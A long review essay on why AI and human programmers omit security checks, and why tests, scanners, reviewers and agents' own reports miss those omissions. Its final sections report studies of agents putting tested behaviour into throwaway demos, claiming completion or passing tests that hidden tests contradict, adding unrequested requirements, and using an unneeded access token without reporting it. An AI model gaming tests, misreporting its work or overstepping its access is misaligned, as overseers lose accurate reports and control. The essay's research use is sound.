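Every major operating system implements TCP, the protocol that delivers data reliably across the Internet. TCP was standardized in 1981, and later RFCs tightened its security rules as researchers found new attacks. *Uncovering Gaps Between RFC Updates and TCP/IP Implementations* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of these RFCs with seven versions of Linux, Android, FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each system implemented each RFC, then checked its 56 answers against their own analysis of the code. The model correctly identified 15 departures from the RFCs, and its reported recall of 83.3% implies that there were 18 in all.

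All seven systems implemented the original standard, and all 15 departures concerned RFCs from 2010 or later. Most of the departures were missing mechanisms. Six systems lacked the newest method of authenticating a connection, and four never replaced a secret key. TCP numbers the data it sends, and an outsider who can guess the starting number may be able to interfere with the connection. Systems therefore calculate the starting number from a secret key, and an RFC recommends replacing the key occasionally so that nobody has unlimited time to work it out. FreeBSD 13.3 replaces its key, but Linux 6.9 keeps the same one until the machine restarts, and users notice no difference.

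The count of 15 is rough. It leaves out Linux 6.9, which also lacks the key renewal missing from the four systems counted. Three of the 15 are unfair to the programmers because Linux 2.6.39 (2011) and Linux 3.6 (2012) came out before some of the RFCs they are faulted for not following. The comparison mainly shows that old code becomes outdated when its standard changes, whereas a new program, whoever writes it, can start from the current RFCs.

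In internet routing, the standards themselves caused some of the flaws. Networks announce which blocks of addresses, called *prefixes*, they can reach, and the routing protocol doesn't stop a network from claiming another's prefix. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a prefix sign a statement naming the network that may announce it. Programs called validators download these statements and determine which ones to trust.

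Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Drafts*, fed about 20 million altered RPKI files to the three main validators. All validators should give the same result for the same file, so a disagreement points to a fault somewhere. The researchers found 61 distinct kinds of disagreement. In 38 of them, a validator did not follow a clear rule, although in 16 of those the rule only kept files tidy and did not affect security. They traced the other 23 to the RFCs.

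About 50 RFCs specify RPKI, and several of their flaws left programmers with no safe reading:

- **Conflict.** One RFC says that a certificate must not contain any extension the document doesn't mention. Later, the same RFC allows validators to ignore extensions they don't recognise. A strict validator and a lenient one can both claim to follow it.
- **Scattered definitions.** The same RFC forbids extra "fields" without defining the word, and relies for the rest on an older RFC that also speaks of "attributes". The developers of the validator Fort concluded that a certificate could not name the issuer's organisation. Amazon's certificates did, so Fort treated more than 6,000 Amazon prefixes as unprotected.
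- **Vagueness.** Validators must limit how long a chain of repositories they will follow, so that an attacker can't keep them busy indefinitely, but the RFC gives no number. The three validators stop at 11, 30 and 31. None limits how many repositories can branch off at one level, which the RFC doesn't mention, and an attacker can stall all three that way.
- **A rule that programmers reject.** Another RFC tells validators to keep downloading even when a server's HTTPS certificate is invalid, because the RPKI files carry their own signatures. None of the three does so. An older validator obeyed the rule, and somebody registered its behaviour as a vulnerability.

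The last example shows a problem with counting unmet requirements, since the program with the vulnerability report would score better. An AI tool working from these documents would encounter the same contradictions.

Few of the disagreements matter now. When Jacobsen and colleagues ran the validators on the real RPKI data in January 2025, they found only two lasting causes of different results, which affected up to five and 11 entries respectively. They still want the RFCs fixed, because an ordinary change to someone's certificates could trigger any of the other disagreements, as happened to Amazon.

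### New servers for an established protocol

Developers had spent years correcting TCP and RPKI software. Servers for MCP, the standard that connects AI models to outside tools, are newer, since MCP appeared only in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working servers on the public Internet. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone without authentication, 2,312 used fixed keys or tokens, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one, intended for a company's internal use, exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

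The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers for nine flaws. Many of these servers are go-betweens, which log the user in and then use OAuth again to reach an outside service on the user's behalf.

| Where the flaw arises | What the server fails to do | Servers affected (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Restrict the redirect addresses that an unknown client may register | 114 |
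| Client registration | Refuse a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Access to an outside service | Use PKCE there as well as with its own clients | 12 |
| Access to an outside service | Protect the return address it sends along with the request | 7 |
| Clients on users' own devices | Insist on PKCE in its secure form | 81 |
| Clients on users' own devices | Show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 |
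| OAuth in general | Compare the redirect address properly with the registered one | 28 |
| OAuth in general | Reject an authorization code that a client has already used | 6 |
| OAuth in general | Tie the reply to the user's session with an unpredictable value | 3 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The most common one in the table, accepting any address, is the weakest evidence of omitted requirements. MCP permits open registration so that any client can connect, and these servers used that permission carelessly rather than breaking a clear rule. The 81 servers that don't insist on PKCE are better evidence, because OAuth 2.1 requires it. Twenty-eight servers mishandled the comparison of redirect addresses, a check that Cloudflare's Kenton Varda knew about and still forgot. The sample may exaggerate the problem, since the researchers could test only servers that register clients automatically,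 and strict company access controls kept them out of 316 others.

We mostly don't know whether people or AI tools wrote these servers, because the survey didn't record authorship. Many date from a period when AI coding tools were common, but an older result suggests that the flaws could have arisen without AI. According to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, a 2022 study called OAuch found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and researchers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it. A higher share of MCP servers, 68%, had weak PKCE, but MCP's rules were also changing quickly. The first version required no authentication, and three revisions in 2025 added and then reworked the OAuth requirements.

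Missing authorization has also become more prominent in software generally, rising from ninth place to fourth in MITRE's 2025 list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, as Liu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*. The ranking can't show that AI coding tools caused the rise, although the timing fits their spread. It covers reported vulnerabilities regardless of who wrote the code, and people often report flaws years after the code was written. For example, Liu and colleagues found that an AI-written patch for a known flaw in Apache InLong, a data-processing system, also fixed an access-control flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years.

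### Programmers with and without an assistant

Controlled experiments avoid the problem of unknown authorship. One of the earliest, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), gave security-related tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. *Lost at C* (2022) reported a milder result for 58 students writing a shopping-list program in C. Those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Both experiments used versions of Codex, an OpenAI model that is long obsolete.

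For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional Java developers. Each developer did two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to use OAuth to count the unread messages in a Gmail account. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one each developer did with Copilot, and told all the developers that their code would be judged on security as well as function.

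Copilot helped more developers produce a working OAuth program (20 of 22 succeeded with it and 10 of 22 without), but it made almost no difference to security. No program in either condition was fully secure. Every encrypted connection lacked the check that the server's certificate belongs to the server's name, and every OAuth program lacked both PKCE and the value that ties a reply to the user's session. Because these omissions were universal, the experiment can't show which group is more likely to make them, but it does show that experienced developers who were told that security counted left out the same requirements with and without AI. Few of them realised this; in the OAuth task, five developers working alone and two with Copilot said that their solution was insecure.

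A larger experiment found hints that AI helps. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build log-in and link-management functions for a website, using either no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Out of five possible flaws, the programs avoided an average of 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. The table shows how many of the working programs had each flaw.

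| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| User input can alter a database command | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| User input can run as code in a web page | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Server can't tell whether the user intended a request | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Input not properly validated | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini seems to have helped most with passwords and database commands. A program for this task has to store a password and query a database anyway, and a model can write the safe version of that code as easily as the unsafe one. Confirming that the user intended a request takes a separate mechanism, which nearly everyone left out and which the website works without. This explanation is tentative because the researchers didn't test the flaws separately.

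Programming experience predicted more secure code, but the paper gives two different sizes for the effect. It reports both a 23% and a 43% increase in the odds for each additional standard deviation of experience (about five years). Prior security experience made no significant difference. The groups were similar in experience, but Jost and colleagues excluded 30 participants for using the wrong tools and then scored only working programs, which left 41 programs in the free group and 50 in the paid group. After these exclusions, the people who wrote the scored programs may no longer be fully comparable between groups.

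Neither recent experiment reproduces the harm that Perry and colleagues found. Better models could explain this, but so could different tasks and participants. All three experiments tested people who could accept, change or reject an assistant's suggestions, which differs from having an agent build a whole application.

### Human and AI versions of the same code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared human-written code with code that AI models wrote without a person's help. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and had three AI models write their own version of each from its *docstring*, the short description programmers attach to a function. They then used automated tools to check the human and AI versions for security weaknesses. The AI versions had more weaknesses, and more severe ones, in Python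 and Java. In C, the human versions had more high-severity weaknesses, mostly errors in handling memory.

The AI functions were also about half as long. In C they averaged 11 lines, compared with 26 for the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the missing lines include error handling, edge cases and input validation. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the code's size and structure and didn't count missing checks.

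Matching functions this way controls for the task's purpose but not for the information available to the programmer or model. The human authors knew the surrounding project, and many of their functions had been through years of corrections. The models had only a description, which may not have mentioned a check that somebody added after an incident. The models were also old. When the researchers tried the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the most error-prone tasks, about a third of its functions still had security findings, but there is no comparable figure for ordinary human-written code.

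Other comparisons favour AI, but they also have problems. Mousavi and colleagues describe an earlier study that tested Copilot in situations where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot repeated the vulnerability about a third of the time. The human failure rate was 100% by design, so any other programmer, human or AI, would probably have looked better. The SusVibes benchmark has the same limitation. It can't show that coding agents are worse than people, because people's first attempts failed every task.

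*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging) from AI agents and humans. A smaller share of the agents' merged requests were later found to have introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four periods studied. The study counted bugs of every kind, and agents may have received easier work.

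### Fragile first versions, or a problem of scale

This evidence may mean that first versions are fragile whoever writes them. A human's first version also lacks what Louis Nyffenegger calls "scars", the rules that software acquires after somebody breaks it. The results for the OAuth providers studied in 2022 and for the developers who worked without Copilot support this view. If so, the quickly built AI applications that Deng and colleagues audited did badly largely because nobody had corrected them yet.

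The opposing view is that AI changes the problem even if it omits checks no more often than people do, because it produces more code and people review a smaller share of it. Suppose a team writes 20 features a month and omits a needed check from two of them. Reviewers read all the code and catch one omission, so the other is released. With coding agents, the team produces 60 features a month with the same rate of omission, but reviewers still have time for only 20. They see two of the six omissions and catch one, so five are released, five times as many as before, although output has only tripled.

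Some evidence suggests that people review AI-written code less thoroughly. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) notes that when an agent delivers a complete web application, often nobody reads the lines that determine its security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that open-source maintainers merged many AI-written security patches despite flaws, and that rejections often had more to do with inactivity or missing tests than with clear technical faults. Repeated omissions could add to the problem. Improta and colleagues found that code from different models was more alike than any of it was like human code, so a check that one model tends to omit may be missing from many programs at once.

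These two views are compatible. The argument from scale is the stronger reason for concern because it doesn't depend on whether AI tools or human programmers omit more requirements, which is unsettled. But AI can speed up repairs as well as writing, which weakens the argument. Liu and colleagues tested coding agents on 46 real access-control flaws, and the best agent fixed 79%. However, each task included a description of the flaw, so someone had already noticed that access control was failing.

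## Is a missing check unstated, or beyond the model's ability?

When a program lacks a check it needs, either nobody told the model the check was required or the model could not build it. Farinha calls the first a *specification failure* and the second a *capability failure*. Writing the requirement down can fix a specification failure but not a capability failure. Most benchmarks can't distinguish the two because their prompts leave out the security requirements that their tests check.

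An experiment can test whether a missing check was unstated or beyond the model's ability by adding only the requirements and keeping the model, tasks and tests the same. If the check now appears, the model could already build it. If it is still missing, the model may be unable to build it, but the added list may also have left it out, or the test may reject correct code. In one BaxBench scenario, Farinha's list had 41 requirements, but none limited how much work a user's search pattern could cause the server. The programs written with and without the list both failed the test for this weakness. A prompt that named the weakness produced a program that passed.

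A competent programmer knows to protect passwords without being told, so a model that has to be told arguably lacks a skill. This is partly a dispute about words, but the remedy depends on which skill is missing. A prompt is enough if the model can build the check; otherwise, the model needs more training or a human programmer.

### Adding the requirements

Farinha drew the requirements from a security manual he had written. A server matched words in each task to parts of the manual and returned the names of requirements but no code. He used two benchmarks: DualGauge, which consists of short programming tasks and uses a language model to judge the test results, and BaxBench, which attacks finished web back ends. For DualGauge, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 fetched the requirements itself and wrote 59 Python programs. For BaxBench, another agent selected the requirements and put them in the prompt,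 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 programs in one attempt each.

| Result | DualGauge, without | DualGauge, with | BaxBench, without | BaxBench, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Working and secure | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |
| Secure share of working programs | 48% | 90% | 65% | 86% |

In Farinha's main result for DualGauge, the share of programs passing every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The increase is far too large to be chance, but this rate also counts broken programs. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed all their security tests, 17 failed at least one functional test, and in two of those the program never ran as intended. The secure share of working programs, calculated here from his counts, shows a similar increase, though it compares different sets of programs.

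On BaxBench, the share of working programs that were secure rose mainly because fewer programs worked. The number that were both working and secure rose by only one. Security did seem to improve in the 17 scenarios where every security test finished both with and without the requirements. In four of them, the program was insecure without the requirements and secure with them, and the reverse never happened, though this difference could be chance. The share of all programs that were both working and secure did not improve significantly on either benchmark, and it fell slightly in two more BaxBench runs in which an agent wrote the code.

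Stricter code caused much of the loss. Six BaxBench programs that had worked without the requirements failed with them. One didn't start because the benchmark's 11-character secret was shorter than the program now allowed. Three others rejected a short password, an unexpected field and a request that didn't state its content type. The remaining two had real mistakes, such as a validator that rejected every valid input. When Farinha replaced the benchmark's weak test values with ones that met published standards, results were better with the requirements in one of the two agent runs (20 programs against 17) and the same in the other. He chose these changes after seeing the original results, so this comparison is weak evidence.

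Farinha tested his own manual and server, and no outside expert has reviewed the manual's content. Each experiment used one model and one attempt per task. With 28 scenarios, he had only about a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-percentage-point improvement in the joint rate. He had also used 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks in trial runs while settling the instructions. The manual and server are public, so others can repeat the work with more tasks.

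### A reminder that names nothing

BaxBench's own results, which Farinha reproduces, come from a larger set of tasks. They show how Claude Opus 4.5 did with three prompts, averaged over 14 frameworks.

| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| List of the weaknesses tested | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

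The general reminder, which tells the model only to follow good security practice, raises the joint rate by four fifths as much as the full list does. In those cases the model could already work out which checks were needed and only had to be told that security mattered. Even with the full list, 15% of the working programs were insecure. BaxBench calls the full-list prompt unrealistic because a developer would have to anticipate every weakness in advance.

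### Chips whose security rules are in another file

Hardware designers also write code, in languages that describe circuits, and a manufacturer can't patch a flaw in a finished chip. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, built 392 tasks from 98 real chip components in four of these languages. The task descriptions covered what a component does but not its security rules, such as clearing a secret from memory before reuse. Real projects also keep security rules separate from functional descriptions. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, lists 283 countermeasures in separate configuration files, so a model given only the functional descriptions doesn't receive them.

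With that description alone, five models passed the functional tests 76.3% of the time and the security tests 23.3% of the time. When the researchers asked each model to write its own security analysis first, the security rate rose to 54.2%. Naming the type of weakness raised it to 59.4%. The models could therefore work out most of what was missing but didn't unless prompted. Their reasoning mode was off, so part of the gain may have come from thinking before writing code.

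When the prompt named the weakness, the functional rate fell to 60.1%, but the joint rate rose from 19.0% to 50.2%. Yang and colleagues recovered most of the lost function with a system that infers specific obligations from the description. The model writes a working draft, then revises it to meet those obligations. With this system, the functional rate was 71.9% and the joint rate 61.6%, so part of the loss of function under security prompts comes from asking for function and security in one step.

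The system still failed in 3,765 of 9,800 runs, and in 73% of those failures the model had received obligations to implement. These failures include programs that were secure but didn't work and programs that failed both the security and functional tests, so the 73% figure doesn't measure how often the model was unable to build a security check. In about 10% of all runs, the component worked but was insecure.

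### Fixing a flaw that somebody has described

Repair tasks give the model more information than a list of requirements does, because they describe what is wrong. *SWE-Bench 5G* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 210 bugs from open-source software that runs mobile networks. Most were crashes or missing checks on input. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on 50 of the bugs, with and without a short summary of the relevant passage from the 5G standard. It fixed 12 bugs without the summary and 15 with it. All three extra fixes were among the 20 bugs where the standard determines the correct behaviour. The summary made no difference to the other 30, which called for ordinary defensive programming. This result is consistent with some failures coming from missing information, but three bugs are too few to show that they did.

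Across all 210 bugs, the four models tested, all of them old, identified the problem more than 91% of the time but fixed only 10% to 30%. Many of the patches were incomplete. For example, some guarded one use of a missing value but left another unguarded. These figures probably understate what the models could do, because the tests for about two thirds of the bugs checked for particular text in the source code, so a correct fix written differently could fail.

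Some failures that look like a lack of ability come from missing information about the project. Liu and colleagues described each of their 46 access-control flaws to models and explained how someone could exploit it. Models that saw only the files changed by the official patch and had one attempt fixed 38% of the flaws on average. The rate rose to 51% when a small program reported badly formatted patches to the model, and to 66% when the model could also ask for other files. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 30% to 75%. In one failed attempt, a model wrote a check for whether an account was "disabled", but the application recorded whether it was "active". The model had not received the file that would have shown this.

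The two full coding agents in the study fixed 78% of the flaws on average and failed to fix the rest, even though they had a description of each flaw and access to the whole project. Across all the models and set-ups, 2,735 patches could be applied and built, and 810 of those failed a test. Liu and colleagues had a language model classify the mistakes in the 810, and three researchers checked a sample. The most common mistake, found in 23% of the 2,735 patches, was a rule that allowed or refused the wrong requests. Only 6% put the check in the wrong place.

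Not all of that 22% was beyond the models' ability, because the intended access rule was often not written down anywhere. Five of the 46 official patches, written by human programmers, also failed at least one of the same tests. One stopped patients from seeing other people's appointments but also refused a legitimate patient whose appointment came first in the list. The project took almost two years to correct it.

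### Training that rewards working code

Training may explain why models that can build these checks still need a reminder. Developers of coding models often reward programs that pass functional tests, so a model gets no reward for adding an ownership check that no test covers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *AuraForge* that the public training sets for coding agents rely largely on functional tests. They trained a small model on solutions that had also passed security tests. On SusVibes, the share of its programs that were both working and secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%, mostly because more of them worked. Among the working programs, the secure share rose only from 16% to 21%.

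In *SecureVibe*, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks where both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden security requirement, and it tended to stop once the functional tests passed. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that training caused this behavior.

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen on examples of security planning, coding and testing. On web back ends, the share of its working programs that were secure rose from 55% to between 67% and 70%, depending on the method. On feature requests based on past vulnerabilities, the share rose from 23% to at most 26%. Training on secure solutions alone lowered it to 15%, apparently because the model learned to copy the working parts without learning to look for risks. Training can change how often a model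 adds unrequested checks, but the improvement depends heavily on the kind of task.

Tests can create a similar pressure within a session. In the protocol experiment by Li and colleagues, attacks on MiniMax 2.5's HTTP programs succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to run and 42% when it could run functional tests. Li and colleagues suggest that repairs made to pass the tests introduced new weaknesses. Most of the other models showed no such harm. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more extreme case that did not involve security. Agents that could run the tests put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library they had been asked for unused or missing.

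A model rewarded for passing security tests can learn to satisfy those particular tests instead of the requirement behind them. According to *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), measured security can improve during training or repeated repair without a matching improvement on tests the model has not seen.

### Many instructions at once

A model may also miss a stated requirement when it is given many others. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises several measurements of this. In 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. At 500 words, the best model included only 68%, and most errors at high counts were omissions. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, and by 80 rules almost no answer satisfied all of them. Dropped instructions are easy to overlook because, as *Instruction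 Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out, they cause no error message.

Other studies found that compliance declines at much smaller numbers of constraints. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that none of 15 models could reliably satisfy more than five or six constraints together. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) and *SWE-IF* (2025) found the same kind of decline in programming tasks.

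A model becomes less likely to follow every rule as rules are added, partly because each rule is another chance to fail. If it follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of 20 rules in 67% of answers but all of 80 rules in only 20%, even though it handles each rule equally well. Some rules are also hard to satisfy together, and *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes some of the decline to such pairs. In security, one might be a strict input check and a requirement to accept an old client's requests.

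Most of these studies used rules about wording or format, which may be easier or harder to remember than a security check. The closest evidence on coding agents comes from *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), in which an agent followed one simple rule about equally well whether its instruction file had 25 lines or 500, but less often as it wrote more code in a session.

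In most of the benchmarks, no instruction mentioned the missing check, so the number of instructions can't explain why it was missing. It could explain some of the checks still missing after somebody supplies the requirements. In 41 of Farinha's 59 DualGauge sessions, the server's answer was so long that Claude Code saved it to a file, and the agent then read only part of it.

### How much each cause explains

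The clearest comparison is of programs that work but are insecure. The table uses the published rates to show outcomes per 100 tasks before and after the prompt included requirements or the name of the weakness.

| Experiment | Working but insecure | Working and secure | Not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farinha, DualGauge | 22 → 3 | 20 → 31 | 58 → 66 |
| Farinha, BaxBench | 32 → 11 | 61 → 64 | 7 → 25 |
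| BaxBench's own results, weaknesses listed | 30 → 12 | 56 → 69 | 14 → 19 |
| Yang and colleagues, weakness named | 57 → 10 | 19 → 50 | 24 → 40 |

Supplying the missing information reduced the number of programs that worked but were insecure by 59% to 85%. The number that were both working and secure rose by less, by 11% to 54% of the size of the original working-but-insecure group. The difference is the net number of programs that stopped working. Some of these were correct but failed a carelessly written test, and others broke because the model made a mistake while adding the check. An unstated requirement therefore probably explains about half of the gap in these experiments, and possibly much more.

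Between 15% and 41% of the original group remained, which is a rough estimate of the capability failures but also includes requirements that the added text did not cover or that the model overlooked. This range is consistent with two other results. Agents failed to fix 22% of described access-control flaws, and a third of DNS programs still lacked a working letter-case check after Li and colleagues added the rule to the specification.

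Training may be why a model needs to be told about a check it already knows how to build, so training and the missing requirement can both explain the gap. Nobody has measured how much training contributes. The number of instructions probably explains very little of the gap in these experiments, but it could matter more for a standard with hundreds of requirements.

These estimates come from short programs, web back ends and chip components. The gap is wider for features added to large existing projects, even when the prompt includes a general security reminder. The split between unstated checks and checks beyond the model's ability could be different in those projects.

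## Why do tests, reviewers and the agents' own reports miss what was left out?

To catch missing checks before release, most teams rely on some mix of tests, automated scanners, the agent's own report and a reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model. These safeguards mostly examine the code that exists, or compare it with tests and plans that may omit the same requirement as the code.

### Tests and AI reviewers

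*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) studied *silent failures*, patches that pass their tests but leave or create a security flaw. The researchers gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, programs that organise how one or more models work on a task. In 85 tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the study's rates don't describe current agents, and it is more useful for seeing how flaws get past the checks.

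The researchers checked each of the 1,030 usable results at four levels:

1. **Syntax.** The code parses without errors.
2. **Function.** The code loads and passes the available tests.
3. **Static analysis.** Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for known dangerous patterns, finds nothing severe.
4. **Exploitability.** A formula estimates the risk. The score rises if user input and a dangerous operation appear in the same patch, and falls if the patch contains recognised safeguards.

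Many projects accept a patch once it passes the first two levels. In the study, 252 results passed those two but failed at least one of the other two. A researcher read all 252 and confirmed 170 silent failures. Of these, 82 (48.2%) were omissions, 52 (30.6%) were vulnerabilities the agent introduced, and 36 (21.2%) were defences too weak to work.

In one confirmed case, a program built an operating-system command from a user's input. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but the program still passed the input to the command shell. The tests used only harmless inputs, so they passed. In 42 of the 82 omissions, including this one, the agent kept a dangerous call that it should have replaced. It left out an entire security control in only 22.

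The second number, 48.2%, is probably too low. The tools at the third and fourth levels mainly look for dangerous patterns in the code, and a function without an ownership check may not contain any. The 48.2% is therefore the share of omissions among only the failures that these tools could flag. Bai and colleagues describe their 170 cases as a conservative count.

Weak defences pose a different problem for reviewers than omissions do, because the reviewer finds the check they were looking for. One agent tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by comparing file paths as text, which doesn't reliably show whether a file is in the folder. Weak defences had a higher average risk score than omissions.

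Four of the frameworks split the work among several roles, such as planner, engineer and reviewer, all played by the same model. In one task, a program had to read files that users named. The planner listed the steps for reading a file and formatting the reply, but didn't mention that users must be restricted to a safe folder. The engineer followed the plan. The reviewer checked that the program was functionally complete, but not how it handled file paths, and approved it.

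This sequence was common. The frameworks with several roles produced 115 of the 170 silent failures, and in 87 of those the flaw followed one of three routes from the plan or design past a reviewer. But these figures don't measure how often AI reviewers catch flaws, because the 170 exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and the engineer then fixed. The frameworks with several roles averaged more silent failures each than the single-agent ones (about 29 against 18), partly because they also generated unrequested configuration files, some of which contained new flaws.

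An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these cases make up 107 of the 170 failures. Since every framework used the same model and similar prompts, the cause could be the model, the prompts or the tasks.

### Scanners that trace data

Static scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep examine source code without running it. They find injection flaws by tracing data through the program. A rule lists the *sources*, where user input enters, and the *sinks*, the operations that untrusted input must not reach unchecked. The scanner reports any path from a source to a sink that has no step to make the input safe.

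A missing authorization check doesn't create an unsafe path from user input that a scanner could trace. In the function that returns an invoice to any logged-in user, the invoice number passes safely from the request to a database query. The correct version handles the number the same way but adds a condition that the invoice must belong to the user's account, so tracing the number can't distinguish the two versions. Scanners do have some rules for authorization, but these check for a common safeguard, such as a login requirement, which both versions have.

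Duarte and colleagues built their detection system, Absentia, to infer the missing rule from the rest of the application. It first maps every route and the code behind it. An agent then takes one route at a time, lists the invariants that the route should guarantee, and looks for the code that enforces each one. The agent reports the route if it can describe a request that an invariant forbids but the route would accept.

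The researchers tested Absentia on 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications. They chose recent flaws, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training, and also ran each tool on the repaired code.

| Tool | Flaws found (of 30) | Found, and not reported in the repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| Agent without Absentia's procedure | 3 | 3 |
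| Absentia | 19 | 17 |

Semgrep produced 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions, but none of them identified any of the 30 flaws.

The agent in the third row used the same model as Absentia, MiniMax-2.5, but was told only to audit the application. It could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it judged the audit finished. It mostly lacked a way to make sure it looked everywhere. When the researchers made the model examine every route separately, it found 18 flaws even without the step of listing invariants. Adding that step uncovered one more flaw and cut the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77.

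Absentia's reports still need checking. Claude Opus 4.8 checked a sample against the code and confirmed 51%. A security researcher judged a smaller sample without seeing Opus's verdicts and confirmed 42%, compared with Opus's 50% for the same reports. Results also vary between runs. On the eight smallest test cases, Absentia found 68% of the flaws in an average run, but only half of them in every one of the five runs. A run cost a median of $44, and $316 for the most expensive application.

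Of the 11 flaws that Absentia missed, three were on routes it never found. In the other eight, an agent read the vulnerable route but did not report the flaw. Absentia can also infer a rule from code only if the application contains some sign of it, such as an owner recorded for each invoice. The test cases came from established projects, where other code often shows what the developers intended. A new application that never enforces a rule may contain no such sign.

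### The agent's own account

When a coding agent finishes, it usually reports what it did and whether the tests passed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared these reports with records that the agents couldn't change. Four agents worked on small web applications, each with a three-step task. Claude Code completed 20 applications and the others about 12 each. Every agent worked under three conditions: with no instruction file, with a 278-word file of security and coding rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri fixed the design in advance and wrote hidden tests for each task. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed at the end.

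| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Codex lost almost a third of its score because of a rule that any operation a client might retry, such as a payment, must require an *idempotency key*. This identifier lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The file also told agents to implement exactly what each task asked, and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex required the key even on routes where the task hadn't mentioned one, while the other three agents followed the task. The hidden tests never sent a key, so many of them failed on Codex's code.

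In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although the program passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. In one of these steps, it reported 17 passing tests, while the program passed one of three hidden tests. What it reported about its own tests was true, so Dhuri calls this a gap between the report and the task, not a lie, and accepts that the agent's reading of the rules was defensible.

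Codex had added a requirement, but the same thing can happen when an agent leaves one out, because it writes the code and the tests from one understanding of the task. If it overlooks an ownership check, it will probably not test for it either, and it can truthfully report that everything passes. Codex's messages mentioned the key, so a reader who knew the task could have objected. An omission would be even harder to notice, because a summary of completed work doesn't list checks that the agent never considered.

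Dhuri examined 504 steps by four agents. The agents said that tests passed in 440 of them and that the task was complete in 209. Codex claimed completion in 11 steps where fewer than half of the hidden tests passed, and no other agent did so. Dhuri could trace the commands that Claude Code and Codex ran, and the record shows a test run before the final message in every step by these two agents. But Dhuri cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which some agents wrote, without a matching check, that all tests passed.

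The summaries were less complete in another part of the experiment, where agents came across an access token they did not need for the task. OpenCode used the token in nine of its 15 runs, and in three of those nine its final message didn't mention this. The log of the service that received the token recorded its use in all nine runs.

Dhuri ran each combination once, and the 11 steps come from only four applications, because later steps inherited the first mistake. The hidden tests checked the behaviour the task described, so the experiment can't show how often agents fail to report a missing security check.

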